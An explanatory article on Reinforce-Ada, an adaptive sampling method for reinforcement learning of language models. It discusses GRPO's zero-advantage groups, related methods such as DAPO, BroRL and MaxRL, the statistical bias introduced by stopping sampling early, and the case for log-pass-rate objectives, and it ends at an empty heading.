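# Reinforce-Ada: adaptive sampling for reinforcement learning of language models

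## Why can sampling every prompt equally often waste computation?

Reinforce-Ada is a method for training large language models to solve problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted to earn more reward. The model usually makes the same number of attempts at every training problem. With Reinforce-Ada, it keeps making attempts at the problems that have not yet produced anything to learn from.

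Xiong, Ye and colleagues first described *Reinforce-Ada* on 6 October 2025, in a paper subtitled "An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Reinforce-Style LLM Training". They released a second version four days later and a third on 5 December, with a new theory and a new subtitle, "An Adaptive Sampling Framework under Non-linear RL Objectives". The nine authors work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Microsoft Research and the University of Amsterdam. According to the credit appendix, Wei Xiong proposed the idea, developed the core sampling algorithm and wrote the first code and draft. Chenlu Ye worked out the sampling variants with Xiong and proposed computing each prompt's average reward from all its responses. Baohao Liao prepared the data and the released code, Hanze Dong coordinated the project and built the production version, and the other five authors advised.

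### From reward to update

The training prompts are mathematics questions with known answers. The model writes responses to each prompt, and a program compares each response's final answer with the known one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A prompt's pass rate, p, is the probability that the current model answers it correctly. The goal of training is to raise the average reward, which equals the average pass rate.

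Nobody can compute that average exactly, since it runs over every response the model could write. Training programs therefore estimate from samples which way to change the model's parameters. The classical estimate, Reinforce, gives a response a to a prompt x the update

(r − b) · ∇ log π(a | x)

where π(a | x) is the probability the model assigns to the response and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises it. The factor in front is the advantage: its sign decides whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size decides by how much. The baseline b is there to cut noise. So long as b does not depend on the particular response, subtracting it leaves the average update where it was and makes single updates less erratic.

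Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and then used for its reasoning model R1, takes the baseline from the responses themselves. The model writes a group of n responses to the same prompt, and response i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one of four responses to a prompt is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all four are wrong, the mean is 0, and if all four are correct, it is 1. In both cases every reward equals the mean, so all the differences are 0 (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model has still written four full solutions and the checker has marked them, but the prompt contributes nothing to the update.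 Xiong and colleagues call this signal loss.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages of prompts whose responses are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For example, a lone success among sixteen responses gets an advantage of +3.87. GRPO therefore gives its largest advantages on the kind of prompt whose groups are most often all right or all wrong, in which case every advantage is zero.

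### How often groups come out uniform

If responses are independent, all n are correct with probability pⁿ and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of a zero update is the sum, pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Pass rate | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | under 1% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 0.1 (or 0.9) | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.01 (or 0.99) | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

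If a model solves a prompt one time in ten, a group of four responses still gives no training signal about two times in three, because all four are wrong. Sampling 32 responses instead of 4 nearly eliminates this problem, but it helps little when the model solves the prompt only one time in a hundred. Version 3 of the paper lists the chance of getting no signal as 19% for a pass rate of 0.1 and n = 8, but that is the figure for n = 16.

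The amount of wasted computation varies widely between training runs. *MR-IQA-2* (2026) reports zero variance in 3,282 of 20,832 GRPO groups (15.75%) for a model that judges image quality. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) studied a small reasoning model already trained for 3,000 steps. Only 41% of its samples came from mixed groups at n = 16, so more than half of the generated text was useless for the update.

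### Is the missing signal really there?

Xiong and colleagues argue that signal loss is mostly a "statistical artifact" of undersampling. Practitioners usually filter training prompts for moderate difficulty, so most prompts should have pass rates between 0 and 1. When all the responses in a group receive the same reward, the cause should therefore be too few samples more often than a prompt the model always fails or always solves.

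Xiong and colleagues' evidence comes from two models and a subset of Open-R1, a public collection of mathematics problems. The first, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, is a small mathematics model from Alibaba. It answers correctly 26.5% of the time with one try per prompt, but with 256 tries it gets at least one correct answer on 81.3% of prompts. The second is the same model after 400 steps of reinforcement learning. The problem is then prompts whose sampled responses are all correct, rather than all wrong. These make up 35.3% of prompts with four responses each (n = 4), but 10.2% at n = 256. So for about a quarter of all prompts, the larger sample includes a wrong answer that a group of four missed.

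That is good evidence that small groups often miss a learning signal, but it doesn't explain every uniform group. Nearly a fifth of prompts stay unsolved after 256 tries, and we can't tell from the data whether their pass rates are very low or zero, or whether the answer key is wrong. In BroRL, 38% of the samples still fell in uniform groups even with 512 responses per prompt. For that model and mix of tasks, sampling too few responses explains only part of the loss, at least within a practical compute budget. The argument for pre-filtering is also weak in one respect, because a filter applied before training relies on initial pass rates, which training is meant to change.

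A correct answer on the 200th attempt may not reflect correct reasoning, because the checker tests only the final answer. A model with a 1% chance per attempt of reaching the right number by luck or bad reasoning would do so at least once in 256 attempts 92% of the time. How often this happens in the Open-R1 data is unknown, but the Reinforce-Ada paper mentions the general problem of "falsely correct responses" in its review of related work. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which Xiong and Dong co-wrote, reports that models sometimes gave wrong reasoning followed by the correct answer. In those cases the prompt itself supplied the answer, which makes this much easier, so the observation shows only that the checker can accept a response with bad reasoning.

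Reinforce-Ada's data preparation is slightly at odds with the artifact claim. Reinforce-Ada sampled 16 responses to each candidate prompt and dropped the prompts with no correct response. By the table above, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 has a 19% chance of being dropped.

### Throwing uniform groups away

The simplest remedy is to discard uniform groups, and Xiong had proposed a version of it six months earlier. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied why GRPO beats plain Reinforce. Their plain version used rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, so an all-wrong group still produced an update that made each of its responses less likely. They changed one component at a time on Llama-3.2-3B-instruct, a small model from Meta. Removing the all-wrong groups brought the largest improvement. Removing only the all-correct groups did little, and dividing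 by the standard deviation added hardly anything once the uniform groups were gone. They concluded that GRPO does better largely because it implicitly skips prompts on which every response fails.

So for a hard prompt, some updates can be worse than no update. Reinforce-Rej, which builds on this finding, drops groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. It averaged 56.4% on three mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, against 56.3% for GRPO and 53.9% for plain Reinforce.

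Filtering alone leaves a batch with fewer prompts than planned. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, fill the gap by "dynamic sampling": the program draws further prompts, generates a group for each and throws out the uniform ones until the batch is full of mixed groups. Their runs used 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. (The October version of Reinforce-Ada cites DAPO for a loss of more than half of prompts "even with n=32", a group size that DAPO's runs did not use.)

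Xiong and colleagues object that dynamic sampling still has to generate the responses it throws away, and that the discarded prompts are often difficult ones, whose rare successes the model then never sees. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a model for Chinese school mathematics, found that dynamic sampling generated up to three to nine times more samples per batch, and that many valid groups also went unused because the batch was already full. In the image-quality work, resampling removed every zero-advantage group but took 1.866 times as many samples and about 40% more training time, and the developers returned to GRPO even though resampling gave slightly better scores. Yu and colleagues had argued that the extra sampling need not slow training, since a synchronised system has to wait for the longest responses anyway, but this depends on having idle hardware to do the extra work.

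The second objection depends on group size. If a prompt has a pass rate of 0.1, DAPO's filter keeps it 81% of the time at n = 16 but only 34% of the time at n = 4.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) criticizes filtering for a different reason. On a hard prompt, a correct response nearly always sits in a mixed group, so filtering barely changes its average advantage. A wrong response usually sits in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. Filtering removes those zeros from the average, so the average penalty on wrong responses grows, without limit as the pass rate approaches zero. The model then learns mainly to avoid the errors it happened to make, and much less to repeat its rare successes.

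### Sampling hundreds of responses, or estimating first

Another option is to make every group much larger. BroRL raised the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 512, partly because of a theoretical argument that unsampled responses can push an update in the wrong direction, and that this effect shrinks as the group grows. The share of samples from mixed groups rose from 41% to 62%. Xiong and colleagues accept that this works but say it requires too much computation to be practical.

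Liu and colleagues dispute how much computation large groups require. On the same hardware, generation ran at 72.4 samples per second with large groups and 36.5 with small ones, because big batches on a single prompt reduce the time processors spend waiting for memory. After 98 hours, the large-group run scored higher than the small-group run did after 134 hours, with a similar total number of samples. The margins were small, 62.62 against 62.02 in mathematics, and the experiment used 64 high-end H100 processors. The large-group run also used 128 prompts per step instead of 512, yet each step still had to generate about five times as many responses. "Prohibitive" is therefore too strong as a general description, but it may well be accurate for a laboratory with eight processors, the number Xiong and colleagues used for their timing measurements. For a prompt that the model solves half the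 time, 512 responses are also far more than needed to find one success and one failure.

The closest ancestor of Reinforce-Ada is GVM-RAFT, the method of Yao and colleagues. RAFT fine-tunes a model only on its own correct responses, and GVM ("gradient variance minimization") decides how many responses each prompt should get. It works in two stages. The model first writes a fixed number of trial responses to every prompt, from which the program estimates the pass rate p and a typical gradient size G. It then divides the main budget among prompts in proportion to

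G / √(p + α / p^(β−1))

with α and β as tuning constants, and refreshes the division every ten training steps. With α = 0 the share is G/√p, so harder prompts get more. The α term reverses this at the extreme and sends the budget towards zero for prompts with almost no successes, on the reasoning that some problems are beyond the model or carry a wrong label. Yao and colleagues report that training converged two to four times faster, counted in update steps.

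Xiong and Dong are criticising their own earlier work here. Reinforce-Ada says that the two-stage scheme discards the trial responses, is hard to run while the model keeps changing, and relies on poor estimates. The table shows why the estimates are poor. With eight trial responses, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 produces no successes 43% of the time, and the program then cannot tell it from an impossible one. Even so, version 3 of Reinforce-Ada includes its own variant that uses estimation.

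### Finding a signal and learning from it

All these remedies respond to a mismatch between what Xiong and colleagues call the inference budget, the number of responses needed to find a useful signal, and the update budget, the number needed for an effective gradient step. The update budget is small. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 with 16 responses per prompt. The inference budget depends heavily on the prompt. If the model's pass rate on a prompt is p, getting at least one correct and one wrong response takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 draws on average, which is 3 draws at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and about 100 at 0.01.

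With a uniform group size, the number of responses generated for each prompt is also the number used in the update, and no single value suits both. Sixteen responses are too many for the prompt that needed three and far too few for the one that needed a hundred. Reinforce-Ada sets the two numbers separately. In the October experiments, the model generated up to 32 responses per prompt, and the update used four of them. Sampling stopped early once there were enough correct responses or, in a stricter variant, enough correct and enough incorrect ones.

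## How does Reinforce-Ada decide how many responses to sample?

The original form of Reinforce-Ada samples responses sequentially and uses the results so far to decide whether to keep sampling a prompt. Its two variants, Seq-Pos and Seq-Balance, differ in when they stop. In December, Xiong and colleagues added Est, which estimates a prompt's pass rate and then sets the number of responses before drawing any.

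### Sampling in rounds

At the start of a training step, the program marks every prompt in the batch as active. In each round, it draws M responses to each active prompt, and the checker grades them. The responses go into a pool for that prompt. At the end of the round, the program deactivates every prompt whose pool meets an exit condition. Sampling ends when no prompt is active or after a fixed number of rounds, so each prompt can get only a limited number of responses.

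Seq-Pos stops sampling responses to a prompt once the prompt's pool holds enough correct ones. Version 1 requires one correct response, while version 3 makes the number a setting, K. Seq-Balance also requires incorrect responses. In version 1, it requires n/2 of each kind, or two correct and two incorrect for a group of four. Version 3 has a separate quota for each kind.

If the program drew responses one at a time with no cap, Seq-Pos would take K/p draws on average. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 would need an average of 10 draws for one correct response and 20 for two. Drawing in rounds generates slightly more responses than needed, because the program checks the pool only after each round, but it lets the hardware generate many responses in parallel. Version 1 requires M to be at least n so that one round can fill a group. With 512 prompts per batch, one step in the October experiments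 could generate up to 16,384 responses, of which the update used 2,048.

Xiong and colleagues took the idea from successive elimination, an algorithm for "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machine arms with unknown average payouts and tries to earn as much as possible. In the version in Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), all arms start active, and the algorithm tries every active arm in each phase. It gives each arm an interval of ±√(2 log T / n) around its average reward, where n is the number of times it has tried the arm and T is the total number of rounds. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the lower arm is almost certainly not the best, and the algorithm drops it.

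The resemblance to successive elimination is fairly loose. Successive elimination drops an arm by comparing it with the others, whereas Seq-Pos stops sampling a prompt based only on that prompt's own pool. Successive elimination also drops the worst arms and keeps playing the best. Seq-Pos does nearly the reverse, since the prompts that stay active longest are the ones the model fails most often. So the textbook's guarantees about how much reward the gambler loses before finding the best arm don't apply to Seq-Pos.

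Reinforce-Ada also has no fixed budget of responses to divide among prompts. Each active prompt gets M responses per round however many others have exited, although Version 1 describes the method as one that "reallocates" sampling effort. Early exits save computation but don't give the remaining prompts extra responses. A later method, AdaRoll-GRPO, uses a fixed total. In an example from *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026), four questions share 16 responses. Two questions produce mixed results after two responses each, and a learned policy assigns the other twelve to the remaining two.

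### An easy prompt and a hard one

Suppose n = 4, the cap is 32 and each round has four responses. (Version 3 uses this round size for a cap of 32 when it simulates how much sampling is needed.) A hard prompt has a pass rate of 0.1, and an easy one has a pass rate of 0.95. The table shows the average number of responses each method generates and the chance that the final pool is mixed, assuming responses are independent.

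| Method | Responses, p = 0.1 | Mixed, p = 0.1 | Responses, p = 0.95 | Mixed, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 4 | 34% | 4 | 19% |
| Seq-Pos, K = 1 | 11 | 97% | 4 | 19% |
| Seq-Balance | 19 | 97% | 26 | 81% |
| Always 32 | 32 | 97% | 32 | 81% |

On the hard prompt, Seq-Pos is as likely to find a mix of correct and incorrect responses as a method that always draws 32, and it needs about a third as many responses. On the easy prompt, it doesn't help. The first four responses almost certainly include a correct one, so the prompt exits after one round, usually with four correct responses and no signal.

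Seq-Balance keeps sampling the easy prompt because it still lacks incorrect responses. Getting two incorrect responses takes 40 draws on average at this pass rate, which is more than the cap allows, and the prompt meets the exit condition only 48% of the time. In another 33% of cases, the pool has one incorrect response when sampling reaches the cap, which is still enough for a mixed group. In the remaining 19%, every response is correct.

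As the model improves, more prompts become like the second one. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the prompts that Seq-Balance had not resolved by the last sampling round mostly lacked correct responses early in training and mostly lacked incorrect ones later.

Because of the cap, neither variant can guarantee a mixed group. Version 1 nevertheless describes the balanced selection of responses as "guaranteeing" a useful gradient for every prompt, and a table of methods in version 3 states that sequential sampling "always collects mixed outcomes before exit". The table's claim holds for Seq-Balance prompts that meet their exit condition, but not for many easy prompts under Seq-Pos, or for any prompt that reaches the cap with responses that all have the same outcome. Elsewhere, version 1 acknowledges that a prompt may still be unresolved after the last round, in which case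 the method falls back on filtering, as DAPO does.

### From the pool to the update

The pools now differ in size. Xiong and colleagues decided against training on every response because the prompts with the largest pools would dominate the update. A hard prompt might produce one correct response and 31 incorrect ones, and a batch full of such prompts would mostly teach the model what to avoid. They had already found, in their earlier work on filtering, that updates from all-wrong groups can do harm.

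So the program cuts each pool down to n responses. It tries to take half from the correct responses and half from the incorrect ones, and if one kind runs short it fills the gap with the other. The baseline, however, comes from the whole pool:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (correct responses in the pool / all responses in the pool)

Suppose the hard prompt yields eight incorrect responses in its first two rounds, then one correct and three incorrect responses in the third. Under Seq-Pos, sampling stops there, with twelve responses in the pool. The group contains the correct response and three of the eleven incorrect ones, and the baseline is 1/12, or 0.083. The correct response gets an advantage of +0.917 and each incorrect one gets −0.083. With a fixed group of four, sampling would have stopped after the first round, and the prompt would have contributed nothing because all four responses were incorrect.

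A baseline computed from the selected group would be much worse because it would lose information about how often the model solves the prompt, which the pool retains. A group with two correct and two incorrect responses always has a mean of 0.5, whether the model solves the prompt one time in ten or nine times in ten.

Unlike GRPO, version 1 doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one response in a pool of 512 is correct, the standard deviation is about 0.044, and dividing by it multiplies the advantage by about 22.6. Xiong and colleagues feared that such large updates would destabilise training. However, their own pools were much smaller. With one correct response in 32, the factor is 5.7, and when they kept the division in their experiments, the final models performed almost identically. Leaving it out is therefore a precaution for larger caps, and their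 results don't show whether it is needed there.

The rest of the update follows common practice. The program takes several gradient steps on each batch, so the model comes to differ from the one that wrote the responses. To correct for this, the program weights each token (a word or piece of a word) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. A technique called clipping limits the incentive to push this ratio below 0.8 or above 1.28. All tokens in the batch count equally, so longer responses carry more weight.

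Extra sampling is meant to give hard prompts more influence, but cutting every pool to the same size removes that influence. To correct for this, the text of version 3 describes multiplying a prompt's advantages by 1/p̂, where p̂ is the estimated pass rate. For the pool of twelve above, the factor would be 12. The pseudocode for the sequential method omits this factor and uses only the reward minus the mean, so implementing it would produce a noticeably different algorithm from the one in the text.

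Xiong and colleagues released their code for verl, an open-source training framework. Users can switch to adaptive sampling by replacing one call to the function that generates responses. Three settings control the sequential method. One turns on sampling in rounds, another selects the balanced or the positive-focused exit condition, and the third computes the reward statistics from the whole pool. A second release runs on Tinker, a training service.

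### Stopping early biases the average

According to version 1, statistics from the whole pool give a "more robust and unbiased" estimate of how much each response should count. It is fair to call the estimate more robust, since the alternative is to use a group selected so that half its responses are correct. But it is not unbiased, because the responses in the pool help determine when sampling stops.

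*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* describes the same problem. If an algorithm tries an arm twice, and tries it a third time only when the first two rewards were 0, the number of tries depends on the rewards, so the usual results about averages of independent samples don't apply directly. Seq-Pos uses almost the same rule.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, work out the case where sampling stops at the first success. The share of successes in the sample is then 1/N, where N is the number of draws, and its average is

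E[1/N] = p · log(1/p) / (1 − p)

When the true pass rate is 0.1, the average estimate is 0.26. The first draw succeeds one time in ten, and the estimate is then 1, which is too high by 0.9. If the first success takes 20 draws, the estimate is 0.05, which is too low by only 0.05. Early successes therefore raise the average far more than late ones lower it. Shin and colleagues prove more generally that when higher rewards make sampling stop sooner, the sample mean is, on average, either correct or too high.

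Sampling in batches reduces the bias, because a correct first response is then averaged with at least M − 1 others. With rounds of M responses and no cap, the average estimate is p · log(1/(1 − q)) / q, where q = (1 − p)ᴹ is the chance that a round contains no success. For a pass rate of 0.1, that gives 0.16 with rounds of four and 0.11 with rounds of sixteen. A cap of 32 hardly changes either figure.

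Seq-Balance is also biased, because it keeps sampling until it has enough of the rarer kind of response. It overestimates the pass rate on hard prompts, where correct responses are rare, and underestimates it on easy prompts, where errors are rare. With rounds of four responses and a cap of 32, the pool average is about 0.14 when the true pass rate is 0.1, and about 0.93 when the true rate is 0.95.

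An inaccurate baseline does no harm on average if it is independent of the responses being scored, but here the same responses set the baseline and determine when sampling stops. If the baseline is 0.16 instead of 0.10, a correct response gets +0.84 instead of +0.90, and an incorrect one gets −0.16 instead of −0.10. This reduces the reward for a correct response by about 7% but increases the penalty for an incorrect one by 60%. The penalties are still small in absolute terms, and none of the experiments isolates their effect on the trained model.

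This scheme is known in statistics as inverse binomial sampling, which means drawing until a chosen number of successes, K, has occurred. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) credits it to Haldane, who discussed it in 1945. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (Chen, 2007) notes that K/N, where N is the number of draws, is a biased estimate of the success probability p, and that the bias "may be considerable" when K is small. The standard unbiased estimate is (K − 1)/(N − 1).

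That correction doesn't help version 1's Seq-Pos, because with K = 1 the numerator is zero. It also assumes that the sampler draws responses one at a time, with no cap. A simpler remedy would be to compute the baseline from the first round only. That round's size is fixed in advance, so its average is unbiased, but an average of four responses is very noisy.

Even with a corrected baseline, the stopping rule would still affect the update, because it also changes which responses are available to learn from. *SERA* (2026), a later method for allocating samples, makes this point about adaptive sampling in general and cites PAIR, a method that corrects for it by giving more weight to pairs of responses that the sampling rule was less likely to include. The correction is exact only under stated assumptions, including that there is no clipping, but Reinforce-Ada uses clipping.

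Stopping at the first success has one statistical advantage, which is that it makes an unbiased estimate of log p possible. With a fixed number of draws, there is always some chance of no successes, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling* explains that the obvious estimate of log p therefore has infinite bias. This is somewhat relevant here because version 3 recasts the goal of training in terms of log p, although the baseline in Reinforce-Ada is still an estimate of p.

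### Estimating the pass rate beforehand

In October, Xiong and colleagues reported in a footnote that they had tried estimating pass rates within each round and dividing the budget accordingly. They saw no clear gain and kept the simpler rule. Est, the variant they added in December, also uses estimated pass rates, but calculates them before sampling starts. The number of responses therefore doesn't depend on how those responses turn out, which avoids the stopping bias.

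The estimate can come from a value network, which is a second model that learns to predict the pass rate from the prompt, or from a running count of correct and incorrect responses from earlier visits to the same prompt. Before adding new results to the count, the program multiplies the old counts by a decay factor λ, so that results from older versions of the model gradually lose influence. It also adds a Beta prior, which works like a few imaginary results. Without it, a prompt with no successes would have an estimated pass rate of zero, and the formula for its number of samples would divide by zero.

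Suppose, only for illustration, that λ = 0.5 and the prior is worth one correct and one incorrect response. If the record for a prompt has 2 correct responses out of 10, the estimate is (2 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.25. On the next visit, the model gets 3 out of 4 right. The decayed record becomes 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4 correct out of 0.5 × 10 + 4 = 9, and the new estimate is (4 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 0.45. Without the decay it would have been 0.375, so the decay helps the estimate keep up with an improving model.

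A running count is useful only if prompts are repeated. The first time a prompt appears, the estimate depends entirely on the prior, and by the second time the model may have changed considerably. A value network can make a prediction for a new prompt, but the prediction may be poor. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cautions that numerical representations of prompts may carry too little information for a classifier with a fixed set of parameters. Its method, VIP, predicts pass rates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases predictions on similar cases. It then chooses the numbers of responses that minimise the noise in the update.

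Once Est has an estimate p̂, it draws a number of responses proportional to 1/√p̂ and also multiplies each advantage by 1/√p̂. For example, suppose two prompts with estimated pass rates of 0.04 and 0.64 share 20 responses. The values of 1/√p̂ are 5 and 1.25, so the hard prompt gets 16 responses and the easy one gets 4. Each advantage on the hard prompt also counts four times as much, so the hard prompt has 16 times the weight of the easy one, the same as the ratio of their 1/p̂ values. GVM-RAFT, the group's earlier method, used a similar square-root rule for hard prompts.

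Sampling alone could produce the same total weight if the number of responses were proportional to 1/p̂, with no extra factor in the advantage. Xiong and colleagues compared the two schemes and found that the average reward per prompt was similar, but with sampling alone, the average reward per response in the batch eventually fell. They concluded that sampling alone generates too many responses for hard prompts and too few for easy ones.

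If two prompts have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, their average pass rate is 0.5. Dividing 20 responses in proportion to 1/p, where p is the pass rate, gives the easy prompt 2 and the hard one 18, so on average only 18% of the batch is correct. The square-root rule gives them 5 and 15, and 30% is correct. Xiong and colleagues express how far the batch average falls below the prompt average as a covariance between the number of samples and the reward. This gap widens as sampling favours low-reward prompts more.

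Drawing more responses to prompts that the model usually fails lowers the batch average, so a low average doesn't by itself show that the model is learning less. The average per prompt, which is closer to what training is meant to improve, was about the same under both schemes. The ablation does show that sampling in proportion to 1/p fills the batch with failures. Seq-Pos with K = 1 also draws roughly 1/p responses per prompt, up to its cap, but avoids this problem by training on only four of them.

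## Which prompts should get the extra samples, and why?

Small groups waste hard prompts, and the argument for adaptive sampling so far is that the model therefore learns too little from them. But the waste alone doesn't bias training against hard prompts. When a group for a hard prompt does contain both correct and incorrect responses, the update is larger than usual, and on average this makes up for the groups that produced no update.

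Two facts are enough to show this. Call ∇ log π(a | x), the direction that makes a response more likely, the response's score. The average of reward times score is ∇p, the direction that raises the pass rate fastest. The average score on its own is zero, because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so pushing some up must push others down. Now suppose the program samples n responses and gives each one its reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. A response's own reward makes up 1/n of that mean. The other rewards are independent of its score, so their contribution averages out to zero. That leaves

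expected update = (1 − 1/n) · ∇p

With groups of four, the factor is 0.75 at every pass rate. At a pass rate of 0.1, only 34% of groups are mixed, but their average update is 2.2 · ∇p. At 0.5, 88% are mixed, and their average update is 0.86 · ∇p. Multiplying the share of mixed groups by their average update gives about 0.75 · ∇p in both cases.

With this advantage, DAPO's filtering does not bias training toward "mid-difficulty problems", although Reinforce-Ada (version 3) says it does. Filtering keeps fewer groups from hard prompts, but each one counts for more, and the two effects cancel exactly. Refilling the batch with mixed groups then scales up every prompt's contribution to the update by the same factor.

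Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) seem to prove the opposite in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They show that in mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect responses, a correct response to a hard prompt gets too small an advantage on average. With a pass rate of 0.1 and groups of four, the average advantage is 0.68, whereas using the true pass rate as the baseline would give 0.90. But nearly all of that gap comes from a factor of 0.75 that applies to every prompt at this group size, and they acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased when uniform groups are included. Their remedy, giving hard prompts more weight, improved results on five mathematics benchmarks, but it is easier to understand as a change of objective than as the correction of a bias.

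Signal loss adds noise because a hard prompt contributes rare, large gradients. This can slow training, especially with optimisers such as Adam, which take smaller steps when gradients are erratic. More samples would reduce the noise without changing how much weight the ordinary objective gives hard prompts. Changing that weight requires a separate decision.

### Changing what training maximises

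In version 3, Xiong and colleagues decide which prompts should get the extra samples. They maximise the average of f(p), where p is a prompt's pass rate and f is an increasing function, instead of the average pass rate itself. By the chain rule, each prompt's gradient becomes f′(p) · ∇p, so f′(p) is the prompt's weight.

| Objective f(p) | Weight f′(p) | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
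| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| √p | 1/(2√p) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| log p | 1/p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

Version 3 adopts the log objective, under which raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Xiong and colleagues justify this by saying that solving a difficult prompt provides more information than solving an easy one again. They also say that they first tried to extend GVM-RAFT's allocation rule to ordinary Reinforce, found that it couldn't be done, and turned to the log objective because it gave a similar rule.

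A better argument for the log objective is speed. Suppose a single number z controls the pass rate of one prompt through the logistic curve p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and training changes z by gradient ascent at a constant learning rate. Going from a pass rate of 0.01 to 0.5 takes 108 units of time under the ordinary objective and 5.6 under the log objective. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 13 under the ordinary objective and 10 under the log objective. So the ordinary objective is almost as fast once the model succeeds regularly, but much slower when successes are rare. The toy calculation probably exaggerates the difference, because prompts share parameters in a real model and progress on easier ones can improve the hard ones too.

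Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, see no reason to prefer another function f(p) to plain p. If the model is flexible enough, every increasing f has the same optimum: answering every question correctly every time. They compare the choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss, two standard ways of training a classifier that give similar results with enough data. They also point out that log p can't naturally be interpreted as a likelihood when a question has many acceptable responses.

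Davis and Recht are right about the optimum, but a run of 600 steps, the length Xiong and colleagues used, ends well before reaching it. The path training takes therefore matters, and Davis and Recht accept that f may affect it.

The best weighting also depends on the metric. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies a family of weights p^(−γ), with the ordinary objective at γ = 0 and the log objective at γ = 1, and concludes that neither is best in general. Zheng compares updates of equal length and treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters. Under those assumptions, the best weights for the next small step are the derivatives of the metric. If the metric is average accuracy, which Xiong and colleagues report, all prompts should weigh the same. The log objective therefore improves average accuracy less on the next step, and has to make up the difference over many steps by bringing hard prompts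 to the point where they improve quickly.

### Putting the weight in the gradient or in the sampling

A prompt's influence on a batch depends on how many responses it contributes and how much each response's gradient is scaled. To weight a prompt by 1/p, the program can therefore draw the same number of responses for every prompt and multiply the gradient by 1/p, or draw responses in proportion to 1/p and leave the gradient unscaled. It can also draw responses in proportion to 1/√p and multiply the gradient by 1/√p, as Est does.

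Xiong and colleagues reject the first option for small groups because the program has to estimate p from the group, and if every response is wrong there is nothing to multiply. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) chose it anyway in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* and worked out what it achieves. Their method, MaxRL, uses the fact that the average score of correct responses equals ∇ log p. The program samples a fixed number of responses, adds up the scores of the correct ones, and divides by the number of correct ones instead of the number sampled. In practice it also subtracts a baseline. If no responses are correct, it skips the prompt.

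The resulting weight is

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p

which is 1/p times the chance of at least one success. Tajwar and colleagues derive the same result from a series. The gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on, where pass@k is the chance of at least one correct response in k attempts. Sampling n responses keeps the first n terms. With n = 1 only pass@1 is left, which is the ordinary objective.

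By this formula, the objection from Xiong and colleagues is partly right. Explicit weighting still works on hard prompts, but it can't give any prompt a weight above the group size n. At a pass rate of 0.1, the full log weight is 10, while groups of four give 3.4 and groups of sixteen give 8.1. At a pass rate of 0.01, groups of sixteen give 15 instead of 100.

Adaptive sampling can raise that limit with relatively few responses. Davis and Recht note that if the program samples until it has a chosen number of correct responses, and trains only on those, the update is an unbiased estimate of the log gradient. With a target of one correct response and a cap of 32 samples, the weight at a pass rate of 0.1 would be 9.7. MaxRL gives the same weight with 32 responses, while this method would need about ten on average. Seq-Pos is almost the same method, but it also trains on incorrect responses.

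Tajwar and colleagues preferred a fixed number of samples because they thought adaptive sampling would take a lot of compute at low pass rates or be more complicated to implement. In an image-classification test that started from low pass rates, ordinary Reinforce made no meaningful progress, while MaxRL with enough samples closely matched standard supervised training. When they trained two small Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics prompts with 16 responses each, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. With a perfect checker, it also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts per question to reach the same coverage. The log objective can therefore help without adaptive sampling, which makes it harder to attribute gains to sampling alone when a method changes both the objective and the sampling.

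### Dividing a fixed number of samples

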